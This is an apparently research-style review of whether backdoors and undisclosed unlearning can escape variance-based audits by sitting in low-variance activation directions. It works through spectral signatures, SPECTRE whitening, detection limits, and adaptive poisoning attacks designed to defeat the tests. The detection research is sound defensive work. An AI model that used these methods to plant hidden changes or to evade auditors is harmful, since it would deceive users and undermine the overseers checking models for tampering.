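# Can hidden changes to a model escape variance-based audits by sitting in low-variance directions?

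## Hidden changes, variance and the kinds of audit

A neural network uses its weights, which are numbers set during training, to turn an input into an output. A hidden change alters those weights without the user being told and does not show up in ordinary tests. In one family of audits, the auditor searches for such changes by collecting the numbers that the network computes internally, or the weights themselves, and looking for outliers in how they vary. While studying a different problem, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) found in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* that changes placed where a language model's internal numbers vary little are hard to reverse by further training. These changes may also be hard to find, since some auditors look only where the numbers vary most.

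### Two kinds of hidden change

In the classic example, from *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) trained a detector of US road signs to label stop signs as speed-limit signs when they carried a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note. The detector mislabelled 90.3% of stop signs with the square this way. Its average accuracy on clean images was 89.3%, against 90.0% for an honestly trained detector, so a customer who checked it on ordinary photographs would have no reason to reject it. They also stuck a real Post-it note on a stop sign near their office, and the detector labelled the photograph a speed-limit sign with 95% confidence.

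The yellow square is a trigger, and a backdoor is a hidden change that makes a model misbehave when the input contains a trigger. A backdoor is a triggered change, meaning that it affects only inputs with the trigger. In *ToxScreen*, Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) built roughly 800 backdoored language models of 1 to 70 billion parameters, some of which refuse a harmful request unless it contains the word "pls". Performance on ordinary tasks hardly suffered, but some models' results on truthfulness tests changed considerably, so the backdoors were not perfectly hidden.

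An always-on change needs no trigger and acts on ordinary inputs about some subject. The usual example is unlearning, in which a developer makes a language model forget something by adjusting its weights using a forget set (what the model should lose) and a retain set (what it should keep). In one experiment by Xiao and colleagues, unlearning lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta, from 57.6% to 20.2% on questions about hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Its score on MMLU, a broad test of general knowledge, went from 65.1% to 65.0%. Developers usually announce that they have removed dangerous material, but unlearning is a hidden change when they don't disclose it. Xiao and colleagues warn that persistent unlearning could be used to remove safety-related behaviour or to conceal where a model came from.

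An auditor who happens to ask the unlearned model about cybersecurity will notice the gap immediately, but a year of testing the sign detector will reveal nothing unless a test image contains a yellow square.

### Activations, variance and covariance

Each layer of a network multiplies the previous layer's numbers by a matrix of weights, adds constants and applies a simple nonlinear function. The resulting vector of numbers for one input is that layer's activation. A language model computes an activation for every token (a word or piece of a word) at every layer. In GPT-2, a small language model, an activation has 768 numbers, so it is a point in a space of 768 dimensions.

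Two dimensions are enough to show what variance along a direction means. If a layer has only two numbers, its activation for each input can be plotted as a dot on a sheet of paper. The variance along a direction is found by projecting every dot onto a line in that direction and taking the average squared distance of the projections from their mean. If the dots from many inputs form a cloud shaped like a cigar lying on its side, the variance is large along the cigar and small across it.

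The covariance matrix of the activations is Σ = E[(a − μ)(a − μ)ᵀ], where a is an activation, μ is the average activation, and E is the average over inputs. The variance along any direction u of length one is uᵀΣu. The principal components are the eigenvectors of Σ, and the eigenvalue of each is the variance along it. The first is the direction of greatest variance, and each later one is the direction of greatest variance at right angles to all those before it. A low-variance direction, which Xiao and colleagues call a minor component, is one along which activations on ordinary inputs differ little.

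*Isotropic Yet Undecodable* (2026) gives an example of two clouds of dots with the same total variance. One is cigar-shaped, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2 along its two components, and the other is nearly round, with variances of 1.2 and 0.8. The cigar's standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 1.34 lengthwise and 0.45 crosswise. If a hidden change pushes some of the cigar's dots one unit lengthwise, they move three quarters of a standard deviation and are hard to distinguish from the normal dots, while a crosswise push of the same size moves them 2.2 standard deviations.

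Whether an auditor notices the crosswise push depends on the test. A top-variance test looks for outliers along the directions of greatest variance, here the length of the cigar, so it misses a crosswise push. A whitened test first rescales every direction by its variance on clean data, which turns the cigar into a disc and makes a crosswise push easier to detect than a lengthwise push of the same size.

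### Why a few directions carry most of the variance

Real networks are far more lopsided than this cigar. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) measured ten language models and found that the first principal component held between 70% and 99.9% of the variance in the middle layers. Training causes this imbalance. In the small model Pythia-160M, that component's share reached 93% at one middle layer, compared with about 4% in copies with random weights.

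In language models the main cause is a handful of enormous values, known as massive activations, that early layers produce at particular tokens, most often the first in the text. Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs*, proved that one such token is enough to make a single direction dominate. Let M be the squared length of the first token's activation and R the sum of the squared lengths of all the others. The strongest direction then accounts for at least M + αR out of a total of M + R, where α, between 0 and 1, measures how closely the other activations line up with the first. When M is much larger than R, nearly all of the total lies along one direction. They did not subtract the average first, so their quantity is closely related to variance but not identical to it. When they blocked the step that creates the huge value in a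 Llama model with 8 billion parameters, the collapse onto one direction did not happen.

The ranking of directions therefore depends on which tokens the auditor counts. When Delisle and Tan left out the first token, the first component's share of the variance fell from 97% to 3% in Llama-3.1-8B, but stayed above 99% in Qwen-2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba. Image models can behave the same way. In DINOv2, the share was 96% at one layer, but 4% in a version trained with spare tokens that absorb the outliers.

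Training also favours a few directions for more general reasons. Each training step corrects the weights by a matrix called the gradient. *Low Rank Gradients and Where to Find Them* (2025) shows that in two-layer networks this matrix is close to rank two, meaning that it acts mostly along two directions. *Provable Emergence of Deep Neural Collapse and Low-Rank Bias* (2024) connects the gradient's rank to that of the trained weights. Under weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, the weights stop changing when the gradient exactly balances the penalty. They are then proportional to the gradient, so they cannot have a higher rank. *Representations Have Trajectories* (2026) cites older proofs of a similar tendency, which grows stronger as networks get deeper. These results concern simplified networks. Language models have more possible causes, and *Revisiting Anisotropy in Language Transformers*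 (Bernas, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) reviews explanations ranging from uneven word frequencies to the attention mechanism, which moves information between tokens.

Such extreme ratios make whitening harder in practice, because dividing by a tiny standard deviation also magnifies noise. Practitioners therefore add a small floor to every variance first. Delisle and Tan, who whitened activations for a purpose unrelated to audits, set the floor at one ten-thousandth of the largest variance. In Qwen-2.5-7B, the first component holds 99.87% of the variance and more than 3,500 others share the rest. The average variance among those others is less than a hundredth of the floor, so an auditor who whitened with this setting would still leave most of them with very little variance.

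A change confined to low-variance directions can still alter what a model does, because those directions can matter to its output. In *Variance Is Not Importance*, Salfati (2026) found that 2 of GPT-2's 768 dimensions held 90% of the variance after an early layer. Salfati then kept only the strongest directions in the middle of the network and measured perplexity, a score of how badly a model predicts the next token. With 8 directions, which held about 95% of the variance, perplexity rose from 47 to 3,441. With 256 directions, which held 99.9%, it was still 145. *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026) reports that, at some layers, the information that identifies a text's language lies in the directions left over after the top components have taken 98% of the variance. The review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026)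 adds that much of what interests researchers depends on context, which variance alone cannot capture.

### What the auditor holds

Hughes and colleagues argue that whether a defender can detect a backdoor depends on what the defender has available. Four situations matter for tests of variance and tests of weights.

The best-placed auditor has activations from a set of inputs that includes some affected ones, but doesn't know which they are. Someone who holds a poisoned training set is in this position. In *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, Tran, Li and Mądry (2018) used CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs with 5,000 training images in each class. Adding as few as 250 doctored images to the training data made a classifier mislabel close to 90% of test pictures in which a single pixel had the wrong colour, while its accuracy on normal pictures stayed at the usual 92–93%. Because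 the doctored images were still in the training set, they left a trace in the covariance of the activations, the "spectral signature" of the title. Records of live use could serve the same purpose if somebody had already used the trigger. For an always-on change, any collection of text that touches on the affected subject will do.

Many auditors have activations only from clean inputs, which makes triggered changes hard to detect because they may have almost no effect on such inputs. *Can an LLM Find a Backdoor by Reading a Model's Weights?* (2026) notes that tests on ordinary inputs do not find behaviour trained to appear only under a trigger, and that the behaviour can survive safety training. Comparing a suspect model with its original on ordinary text has the same weakness. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (Petrowitsch, Connors and Kapulkin, 2026) found that such comparisons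 work only if the change leaves a trace on that text, and that an attacker can train the trace away. Clean activations are still useful because they provide the normal range with which a whitened test compares later inputs.

An auditor may instead have both the modified weights and the original checkpoint, a copy saved before the modification. The auditor can then subtract one from the other to get the weight difference, which requires no inputs. This is realistic when somebody has fine-tuned a public model (trained it further on a smaller set of data). Sometimes the difference comes as a separate file, called an adapter, but *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors* (2026) points out that the difference may no longer be recoverable after someone has merged the adapter into the main weights. The difference also contains every other change made by the fine-tuning. Petrowitsch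 and colleagues observe that a model also learns to respond to the trigger phrase when it has seen the phrase only in harmless training examples.

The last kind of auditor has only the model's weights. Hughes and colleagues treat this as the realistic case. Their auditor has no training data and no trusted reference model, but does know what kind of misbehaviour to worry about. Some programs classify a model as clean or backdoored from its weights, but according to Petrowitsch and colleagues, developers must first train these programs on many models already known to be clean or backdoored.

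These positions overlap. Anyone with the weights can run the model and collect clean activations, so the last two auditors lack only affected inputs. Many users have less access than any of the four auditors. *An Empirical Study of Output-to-Input Loops for Black-Box Backdoor Detection* (2026) assumes a user who has downloaded a model but can only send it inputs and read its replies, and so cannot run any test of variance.

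### Finding a change and undoing it

Suppose a hidden change moves a model's activations mainly along low-variance directions. In each of the four situations, can an auditor use the covariance of activations or the spectrum of the weights (how strongly the weights act along each direction) to tell the changed model or the affected inputs from honest ones without too many false alarms?

The experiments of Xiao and colleagues do not settle this, because they measured how hard a change is to undo. In their tests, an attacker tries to remove a safeguard from an open model. The attacker knows which subject is missing and has material on it. The tests fine-tune the unlearned model on 80% of the forget set, then check whether knowledge of the other 20% has come back. The attacker never has to work out where in the network the change is.

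An owner may also want to undo a change, to get rid of a backdoor. *Fine-Pruning* (2018) describes an early defence that removes suspect neurons and then retrains on clean data, and tests it on a road-sign backdoor that had a 99.2% success rate. Owners typically do not know the trigger, so they have to retrain without it, which can fail. When Gu and colleagues retrained their US detector on clean Swedish signs, its accuracy was 74.9% on ordinary images and 61.6% on images with the old trigger. A change that survives further training is bad news for an owner trying to remove a backdoor, but good news when the training is an attack.

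An auditor who only wants to find a change may know neither the subject nor the trigger, but does not have to restore anything and may have clean data or an original checkpoint for comparison. Variance also affects finding a change differently from undoing it. In the analysis by Xiao and colleagues, fine-tuning reverses a change more slowly the less the activations vary along its direction. A whitened test divides by that same variance, so a change could be easiest to detect in the directions where it is slowest to undo.

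## When covariance tests can find a hidden change: the mathematics

Top-variance tests and whitened tests both detect extra variance. A hidden change that shifts the activations of some inputs but not others gives the two groups different averages, which adds variance along the direction between those averages. Calculating how much variance this adds shows why one test can miss a change that is obvious to the other.

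### The covariance of a mixture

Suppose a hidden change affects a share ε of the inputs in a collection. Let the activations of the clean inputs have mean μ_c and covariance Σ_c, and let those of the affected inputs have mean μ_p and covariance Σ_p. Let Δ = μ_p − μ_c be the difference between the means. The mean activation over the whole collection is then μ_c + εΔ. The clean mean differs from it by −εΔ, and the affected mean by (1 − ε)Δ.

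Covariance measures deviations from the overall mean, so each group contributes its own covariance plus a term for its distance from that mean. The clean inputs contribute Σ_c + ε²ΔΔᵀ with weight 1 − ε, and the affected inputs contribute Σ_p + (1 − ε)²ΔΔᵀ with weight ε. Since (1 − ε)ε² + ε(1 − ε)² = ε(1 − ε), the covariance of the collection is

Σ = (1 − ε)Σ_c + εΣ_p + ε(1 − ε)ΔΔᵀ.

Tran and colleagues use this formula in the proof behind their test. The last term is what the shift adds to the covariance. Along a unit vector u, it adds ε(1 − ε)(u·Δ)² to the variance, which is largest along Δ and zero at right angles to it. Halving the shift cuts this addition to a quarter, while halving the fraction of affected inputs roughly halves it when that fraction is small.

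The same term appears whenever a collection contains a small group that differs from the rest, such as a few French texts among English ones. An auditor who finds the term therefore has to look at the inputs that produce it before concluding that anyone has tampered with the model.

### Spectral signatures: searching the top direction

The test that Tran and colleagues designed is for someone who trains a classifier on data from an outside source. It has six steps:

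1. Train the network on all the data.
2. Take the training examples that carry one particular label and record their activations at a late layer.
3. Subtract the average activation and find v, the direction along which the centred activations vary most.
4. Score each example by its squared projection onto v.
5. Remove the examples with the highest scores, 1.5 times as many as the largest number of poisoned examples that the auditor expects.
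6. Do the same for every other label, then retrain from scratch on the examples that remain.

The auditor checks each label separately because doctored trucks labeled "deer" form a small, odd group among the real deer. Statisticians had already used the top eigenvector to remove outliers, a method that *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics* (2019) traces to earlier work on learning from maliciously corrupted data. Tran and colleagues also tried their test directly on pixels, where it failed. They argue that a network boosts any signal that helps it predict the label, so a trigger that is faint in the image becomes strong in the activations.

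They prove that the test works if the shift is large enough. Let σ² be a bound on the variance of both groups in every direction. If

‖Δ‖² ≥ 6σ²/ε,

then some cut-off on the distance from the mean along v has fewer than a share ε of the clean examples above it and fewer than a share ε of the poisoned ones below it. The proof first shows that v must point roughly along Δ, because with a shift this large the extra term outweighs the ordinary variance of any other direction. It then applies Chebyshev's inequality, which limits how much of any distribution can lie many standard deviations from its mean. For a finite sample the constant rises from 6 to 10, and the number of examples must be of the order of d log(n)/ε, where d is the dimension of the activations and n the number of examples.

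A shift can fall short of this condition and still be detectable. In one experiment, Tran and colleagues added doctored images of planes to the training images of birds, which moved the average activation by 6.2 units. With 500 planes and 5,000 birds, that implies a squared shift of about 4,600. The condition requires almost 19,000, because the birds' variance along their top direction was about 285. The test still removed all but 7 of the planes.

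The more serious limitation is that σ² has to be large enough to cover the direction in which the activations vary most. A shift along a low-variance direction therefore has to meet a threshold set by the highest-variance direction.

### A worked example

As a made-up example, suppose clean activations have a variance of 100 along their top direction and 0.25 along a low-variance one, so the standard deviations are 10 and 0.5. A hidden change shifts the activations for 5% of inputs by 10 units and leaves their spread unchanged. This adds 0.05 × 0.95 × 10² = 4.75 to the variance along the direction of the shift.

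If the shift is along the low-variance direction, the variance there rises twentyfold, from 0.25 to 5.0. The top direction still has a variance of 100, so a top-variance test still projects the inputs onto that direction, where the affected inputs look like all the others. In a batch of 1,000 inputs with 50 affected, the test would discard 75 inputs, including about four of the 50 by chance.

The shift would have to exceed 46 units, or 92 standard deviations, for the low-variance direction to have more variance than the top one. Affecting more inputs without increasing the shift would not be enough, because the variance along the shifted direction would reach only 25.25 even if half the inputs were affected.

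After whitening, the variance along the low-variance direction is 5.0/0.25 = 20, where a clean collection would show 1.

If the same shift is along the top direction instead, the variance there rises from 100 to 104.75, which is 1.05 after whitening. The top-variance test now uses the right direction, but the affected inputs have moved by only one standard deviation. If both groups are Gaussian, discarding 75 of the 1,000 inputs would remove about ten of the 50 affected inputs.

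| Direction of the 10-unit shift | Clean variance there | Variance there with 5% affected | Largest variance in any direction | Variance there after whitening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-variance | 0.25 | 5.0 | 100 | 20 |
| Top | 100 | 104.75 | 104.75 | 1.05 |

Placing a change in a low-variance direction hides it only from a top-variance test. For a whitened test, a shift of a given length is hardest to detect along the top-variance direction, where ordinary variation is large enough to mask it.

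There is some reason to expect backdoors in low-variance directions. In *When Stronger Triggers Backfire*, Flynn, Goldhirsh and colleagues (2026) proved that for linear models trained with squared loss on Gaussian data, a trigger of fixed strength works best along the direction in which the data vary least. The classifier has little signal there to counteract the trigger. They saw the same pattern when they trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on two classes of CIFAR-10 with 5% of the training set poisoned. Their result concerns variance in the images, so it does not directly show where the shift appears in the activations.

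### SPECTRE: estimating the clean covariance first

To get the whitened figure of 20, the auditor must know the clean variance. Someone who holds a poisoned training set has only the mixture of clean and poisoned data. Whitening with the mixture's covariance divides 5.0 by 5.0, which gives 1, so the signal disappears.

Hayase, Kong and colleagues (2021), in *SPECTRE*, get around this by estimating the clean covariance from the contaminated data. They report that in real activations the shift commonly lies in low-variance directions, which made the top-variance test fail against most of the attacks they tried. For the examples with a given label, SPECTRE works as follows:

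1. Centre the activations and keep only their coordinates along the k directions of greatest variance.
2. Estimate the mean and covariance of the clean examples with a robust estimator, one that a minority of bad points cannot mislead by much.
3. Whiten all the examples with these estimates.
4. Give each example an outlier score.
5. Remove the highest-scoring examples, again 1.5 times the expected number of poisoned ones, and retrain.

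The estimator comes from *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical* (2017). It starts with the ordinary covariance of all the points. If the points came from a Gaussian with that covariance, the covariance would determine the variance of any quadratic function of them. The algorithm finds the quadratic function whose variance most exceeds this prediction, discards points with extreme values of it, and repeats the process with the rest. It stops when no quadratic function has a variance much larger than predicted.

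The worked example shows why this can expose a small, distant cluster. The mixture has a variance of 5.0 along the low-variance direction. For a Gaussian with that variance, the fourth power of the deviation from the mean averages 75. In the mixture it averages about 415, because the affected inputs lie 9.5 units from the mean.

The outlier score in step 4 has to work without knowing how many directions the poison occupies. Let h be a whitened activation and Σ̃ the covariance of all the whitened activations, which would be close to the identity matrix I if there were no poison. The score is

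hᵀQh / tr(Q), with Q = exp(α(Σ̃ − I)/(‖Σ̃‖ − 1)),

where ‖Σ̃‖ is the largest eigenvalue of Σ̃, tr(Q) is the sum of the diagonal entries of Q, and α is a setting. With α = 0, every direction counts equally and the score is proportional to the squared length of h. Ordinary noise from many directions can then drown a signal that occupies only one. As α grows without limit, only the top direction of the whitened data counts, and the score can miss poison that spreads over several. Hayase and colleagues use α = 4. In the worked example, that gives the shifted direction about 55 times the weight of an undisturbed one.

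Step 1 is a compromise, needed because there is too little data. Estimating a covariance robustly in d dimensions takes on the order of d²/ε² examples, according to *Being Robust (in High Dimensions) Can Be Practical*. In the CIFAR-10 experiments, each activation had 4,096 numbers, so d² was almost 17 million, but each label had only 5,000 clean examples.

If k is too small, the test may drop the direction of the shift before whitening can amplify it. If k is too large, the test includes directions in which even the clean data have heavy tails, which mislead the estimator. One attack required k to be at most 55 and another required at least 85. Hayase and colleagues therefore try a range of values. For each k, they remove the suspected examples, recompute the covariance from the rest, whiten all the examples with it and take the average score. They keep the k with the highest average because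 they expect poison to stand out most when the covariance no longer includes it. They find the attacker's target label by the same method.

Step 1 is less likely to exclude a shifted low-variance direction than it seems, because it ranks directions by their variance in the mixture. In the worked example, it ranks the shifted direction by a variance of 5.0 rather than 0.25. A weaker shift or a rarer trigger would increase the variance less.

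### A guarantee for whitened tests

Hayase and colleagues supported SPECTRE mainly with experiments. Wang, Hayase and colleagues (2022) later gave a proof in *Towards a Defense Against Backdoor Attacks in Continual Federated Learning*. In federated learning, many clients train a shared model without sharing their data. In this paper, the server uses SPECTRE to filter out malicious clients. The theorem also covers ordinary training, and they describe it as the first theoretical justification for defences of this kind.

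They assume that the clean and poisoned activations each follow a Gaussian distribution and that the poisoned ones, after whitening, have variance at most ξ in every direction, where ξ is below 1. They measure the separation between the groups as

ρ = ‖Σ_c^(−1/2)Δ‖,

which is the length of the shift in clean standard deviations. In the worked example, ρ is 20 for the shift along the low-variance direction and 1 for the shift along the top one.

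The theorem applies to any positive whole number m. If ρ is at least c_m√(log(1/ε) + ξ) and the number of samples is on the order of d²/ε³, up to logarithmic factors, then with probability 9/10 the poisoned share left after filtering is at most c′_m ε^m. The constants c_m and c′_m depend only on m. With m = 3, a poisoned share of 5% would fall to at most 0.0125% times c′_3. Wang and colleagues do not give values for the constants, so an auditor can't use the theorem to check a particular case.

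The proof starts from the mixture covariance. After accurate whitening, the clean part is close to the identity matrix, so the extra term determines the top direction. The squared sine of the angle between that direction and the true shift is at most a constant times (log(1/ε) + ξ)²/ρ⁴, up to small errors in the whitening. Once the two directions roughly align, few poisoned samples fall below the cut-off, because Gaussian tails are thin.

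The condition is much milder than the one for spectral signatures. At ε = 0.05, Tran and colleagues require the squared shift to be 120 times σ², while log(1/ε) is only 3. Some of that difference comes from the Gaussian assumption, since their proof allows any distribution with bounded variance. For low-variance directions, the more important difference is that ρ compares the shift with the clean variance along the direction of the shift. In the worked example, σ² is 100, so Tran and colleagues require a shift of 110 units in any direction.

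Wang and colleagues also argue that robust whitening is necessary, and they construct a case in which two simpler methods fail. The clean activations have variance σ² in every direction except one, u, where it is far smaller. All the poisoned activations sit at a single point along u, far enough out for the theorem to apply.

Without whitening, the top direction of the mixture can be nearly perpendicular to u if σ² is large enough. The poisoned activations then land near the centre of the clean ones when projected onto that direction. The filter removes only clean samples, so the poisoned share rises.

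Whitening with the ordinary covariance of the mixture fails for a different reason. It gives every direction, including the shifted one, a variance of exactly 1. The top direction is then effectively random in d dimensions and is very unlikely to lie near u.

This second argument applies to scores that use only the top direction. A score based on squared length can still pick up some signal, but that signal is limited. Whitening with the mixture's covariance puts the poisoned cluster's centre at a squared distance of at most (1 − ε)/ε from the overall mean, however far away the cluster was before whitening. When ε is 5%, this limit is 19, which stands out in five dimensions but much less in a hundred. In one of Hayase and colleagues' comparisons, ordinary whitening with their intermediate score removed 203 of 250 poisoned images, compared with 249 with the robust estimate.

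### When both tests fail

Cryptographers have designed backdoors that no efficient test can find, but variance tests also fail for much simpler reasons.

If an auditor's sample contains only clean inputs, ε is zero and the extra term vanishes, however large the shift would have been. Hayase and colleagues acknowledge that SPECTRE needs the corrupted training set. An auditor with clean activations can still use them to score later inputs one at a time.

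In a space of 768 dimensions, the size of GPT-2's activations, the squared length of clean Gaussian data after whitening averages 768, with a standard deviation of about 39. The shift of 20 standard deviations from the worked example adds roughly 400 to a triggered input's squared length. That is about ten times the standard deviation of 39, so the auditor could flag the input the first time somebody used the trigger. The same shift along the top direction adds 1 and would go unnoticed.

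A small or rare shift is also hard to detect. If the affected inputs have the same spread as the clean ones, the whitened variance along the shift is 1 + ε(1 − ε)ρ². A backdoor that worked with a very small ερ² would barely raise this variance above 1.

*Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?* (Seddik and Seddik, 2026) gives a reason to think that such backdoors exist. It analyses a single artificial neuron trained on Gaussian data, with a trigger of strength s added to a fraction ε of one class. Let T be the whitened length of a trigger of strength one, so that a trigger of strength s moves an input by sT standard deviations. If the neuron can learn only a linear rule, the success of a rare trigger depends on εs²T², which nearly equals the whitened variance the trigger adds, so the attack can't keep working without also keeping that extra variance.

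If the neuron can also learn a quadratic feature, success depends on εs⁴T⁴. An attacker who poisons a hundredth as many examples then needs a trigger only 3.2 times as strong, and the extra variance falls to a tenth. Seddik and Seddik conclude that audits based on linear models underestimate attackers. The fall in variance is an inference from their formulas and applies to inputs, not activations. A network that amplifies the trigger in its later layers, as Tran and colleagues describe, could restore some of the signal. A stronger trigger also moves each poisoned example further from the clean ones, so an auditor who knows the clean covariance may still catch individual examples even when the attack can't be detected from the overall variance.

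For a trigger along v, Seddik and Seddik's formula gives T = √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), which is largest where the data vary least. This agrees with Flynn and colleagues, but Seddik and Seddik's commentary describes T as large along directions in which the data already vary.

Too few samples can hide even a strong signal. Nadakuditi and Silverstein (2009), in *Fundamental limit of sample generalized eigenvalue based detection of signals in noise*, studied the same problem for radar and sonar, where an engineer whitens recordings that may contain a signal with recordings that contain only noise. With finite samples, the measured variances scatter around their true values, and a real signal can get lost in the scatter. Let c be the dimension divided by the number of suspect samples. If the auditor knows the clean covariance exactly, a whitened variance is visible only above 1 + √c. If the auditor has to estimate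 it from clean samples, let c₁ be the dimension divided by their number. The threshold then simplifies to

(1 + √(c + c₁ − cc₁))/(1 − c₁),

which grows without limit as the number of clean samples falls towards the dimension. If there are fewer clean samples than dimensions, the estimated variance is zero in some directions and whitening is impossible.

With 768 dimensions and 7,680 suspect samples, the threshold is 1.32 if the clean covariance is known exactly. Estimating that covariance from 1,536 clean samples raises the threshold to 3.5. The whitened variance of 20 from the worked example is above both, but with only 850 clean samples the threshold rises past 20 and the test cannot detect the change. The shift along the top direction, at 1.05, is below the threshold in all three cases. Even with an exactly known clean covariance, detecting it would take more than 340,000 suspect samples.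 These figures are approximate because Nadakuditi and Silverstein assume Gaussian signals and very large samples. Their limit applies only to tests that use the eigenvalues alone.

The floor that practitioners add to every variance also reduces sensitivity somewhat. In the worked example, a floor of 1 lowers the whitened figure from 20 to 5.0/1.25 = 4.

The remaining danger is that the reference set is less clean than the auditor believes. If 1% of the reference inputs carry the same shift, the estimated variance along the low-variance direction is 1.24 instead of 0.25, and the whitened variance drops from 20 to about 4. At 5%, it drops to 1. A robust estimator protects against this only if the clean data are close to Gaussian and the auditor has a reasonable upper bound on the contaminated share.

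Language model activations probably violate the Gaussian assumption badly. For example, a robust estimator could wrongly flag the massive activations at first tokens as a cluster of poisoned examples. Excluding first tokens from the sample would avoid this false alarm, but it would also remove any trace that the hidden change left there.

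## Experiments on poisoned training data

In the main experiments with spectral signatures and SPECTRE, the auditor has the poisoned training set. Researchers judge a test by how many poisoned examples it removes and by the retrained model's attack success rate, the share of triggered inputs on which the model does what the attacker wanted.

### Early results on CIFAR-10

Tran and colleagues measured how two backdoors changed the singular values of a late layer's activations. For a given number of images, the squares of these values are proportional to the variance along each principal component. Adding doctored plane images to the bird images raised the largest singular value from 1,194 to 1,613. Adding doctored car images to the cat images raised it from 1,017 to 1,884, more than tripling the variance along the top direction. For the birds, the second and third values after poisoning (1,207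 and 1,130) were close to the first and second before it (1,194 and 1,116), so the planes had apparently created a new top direction, and the old first and second directions had become the second and third.

Because this signal was so strong, the test worked well. The main results cover eight backdoors, each planted once with 250 doctored images and once with 500. In nine of the 16 runs, the test removed every doctored image. It did worst on planes labelled as birds, where it missed 57 of 250, too few to keep the backdoor working. Retraining on the remaining images cut the attack success rate from 74.2% to 2.0%, compared with 1.2% for a network trained only on clean data. In all 16 runs, the retrained network's attack success rate was within one percentage point of the clean network's, and it kept its usual accuracy on ordinary images.

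The test also worked when the clean examples were not uniform. Tran and colleagues merged cats and dogs into one class, "pets", which spreads out the clean activations, and the test still removed every doctored car image labelled as a pet. They described spectral signatures as a barrier that anyone designing a backdoor would have to overcome.

### Poison outside the top direction

The barrier depended on the trigger and the amount of poison. Hayase and colleagues ran similar experiments, mostly with trucks labelled as deer, and tried several kinds of trigger, including some that used two or three different pixels, which spreads the signature into lower-ranked directions. They also tested activation clustering, a 2018 method that projects the activations onto a few top directions and splits them into two groups, one of which should contain the poison. A real auditor has to guess which group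 that is, but in this comparison the method was always given the right one.

| Trigger | Poisoned images | Removed by spectral signatures | Removed by activation clustering | Removed by SPECTRE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One pixel | 500 | 471 | 375 | 500 |
| One pixel | 250 | 103 | 54 | 249 |
| One pixel | 125 | 0 | 11 | 122 |
| Three pixels | 500 | 147 | 204 | 486 |
| Periodic pattern | 250 | 2 | 40 | 249 |
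| Corner marks on correctly labelled images | 125 | 1 | 17 | 125 |

With 125 poisoned images carrying a one-pixel trigger, the older test made the attack more effective. It discarded only images of real deer, and the attack success rate after retraining was 83.4%, compared with 62.7% with no defence. SPECTRE reduced the rate to zero.

The best evidence about low-variance directions comes from runs in which Hayase and colleagues switched off parts of SPECTRE. With 250 poisoned images from the three-pixel attack, the version without whitening removed none of them. Whitening with the ordinary covariance of the mixture removed 119, and whitening with the robust estimate removed 245. With 250 poisoned images carrying the periodic pattern, the same three versions removed 2, 105 and 248. In a plot of activations from a two-pixel attack, poisoned and clean images overlapped completely along the two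 directions with the most variance, and the directions that separated them had much less variance.

None of these attacks chose its direction by measuring variance, but the poison still ended up in low-variance directions. A top-variance test missed it there, while a whitened test found nearly all of it. This result matches the mathematical prediction, and it is the closest these experiments come to testing whether hidden changes in low-variance directions can escape variance-based audits.

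SPECTRE also failed in some tests where Hayase and colleagues used other pairs of labels. With 125 dogs labelled as cats and a three-pixel trigger, it removed one poisoned image, and the retrained network's attack success rate was 66.8%. With 500 planes labelled as trucks, it removed 374, but the remaining 126 still produced a success rate of 57.6%. They suspect that the network had merged the poisoned and clean activations before the layer they examined. If so, an auditor might do better by testing several layers.

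### Attackers who planned for the tests

The attacker ignored the defence in all of these experiments. In *Revisiting the Assumption of Latent Separability for Backdoor Defenses*, Qi, Xie and colleagues (2022) asked whether an attacker who can only add training examples could plan for it. They designed two attacks to make the activations of poisoned and clean images mix, one using a faint image blended into the picture and the other using small patches. They compared these adaptive attacks with six ordinary ones on CIFAR-10, using 150 mislabelled images each time and averaging over three runs. They tested the attacks against spectral signatures, activation clustering, SPECTRE and SCAn, a 2021 method that also looks for two separate groups within a class.

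| Defence | Poison removed, six ordinary attacks | Poison removed, adaptive blend | Poison removed, adaptive patch | Success rate after retraining, blend | Success rate after retraining, patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | – | 76.5% | 97.5% |
| Spectral signatures | 54–98% | 13.3% | 10.0% | 62.0% | 93.1% |
| Activation clustering | 0–100% | 0% | 0% | 76.0% | 97.5% |
| SCAn | 0–100% | 0% | 0% | 78.2% | 97.5% |
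| SPECTRE | 96–100% | 6.9% | 0% | 69.0% | 94.8% |

SPECTRE was by far the most reliable of the four defenses against ordinary attacks, none of which kept a success rate above 7.7% after it was applied. Against the adaptive attacks, it did little better than chance. It discards 225 images from the class that looks most suspicious, and 225 images picked at random from the right class would include about 4% of the poisoned images. If it removed none of them, it may have picked the wrong class.

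Flipping and cropping the training images can change how well a test works, so Qi and colleagues ran every test with and without these alterations and reported whichever result was better for the defender.

The concealment had costs and limits:

- The adaptive blend attack succeeded on 76.5% of triggered images, compared with 89.0% for the ordinary version. Stronger concealment reduced this further, to 56.5% in the most extreme setting.
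- With 1,000 poisoned images instead of 150, the attacks became much easier to detect. Qi and colleagues conclude that this kind of attack needs a moderate amount of poison.
- A difference between the two groups remained. When they used the true labels to draw the best flat boundary between poisoned and clean activations, the two distributions were still visibly different.
- Other kinds of defence sometimes worked. One that retrains the model with the help of clean data cut the success rates to 9.5% and 19.5%, although accuracy on ordinary images fell from about 92% to 81%.

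These attacks show that poisoned and clean examples do not always form separate groups. They reduced the separation as a whole, so they do not test whether a change can hide in a low-variance direction. Qi and colleagues measured the separation with the silhouette score, which here runs from 0 for complete overlap to 1 for clean separation. Ordinary attacks scored between 0.26 and 0.47, and the adaptive ones scored 0.11 and 0.09.

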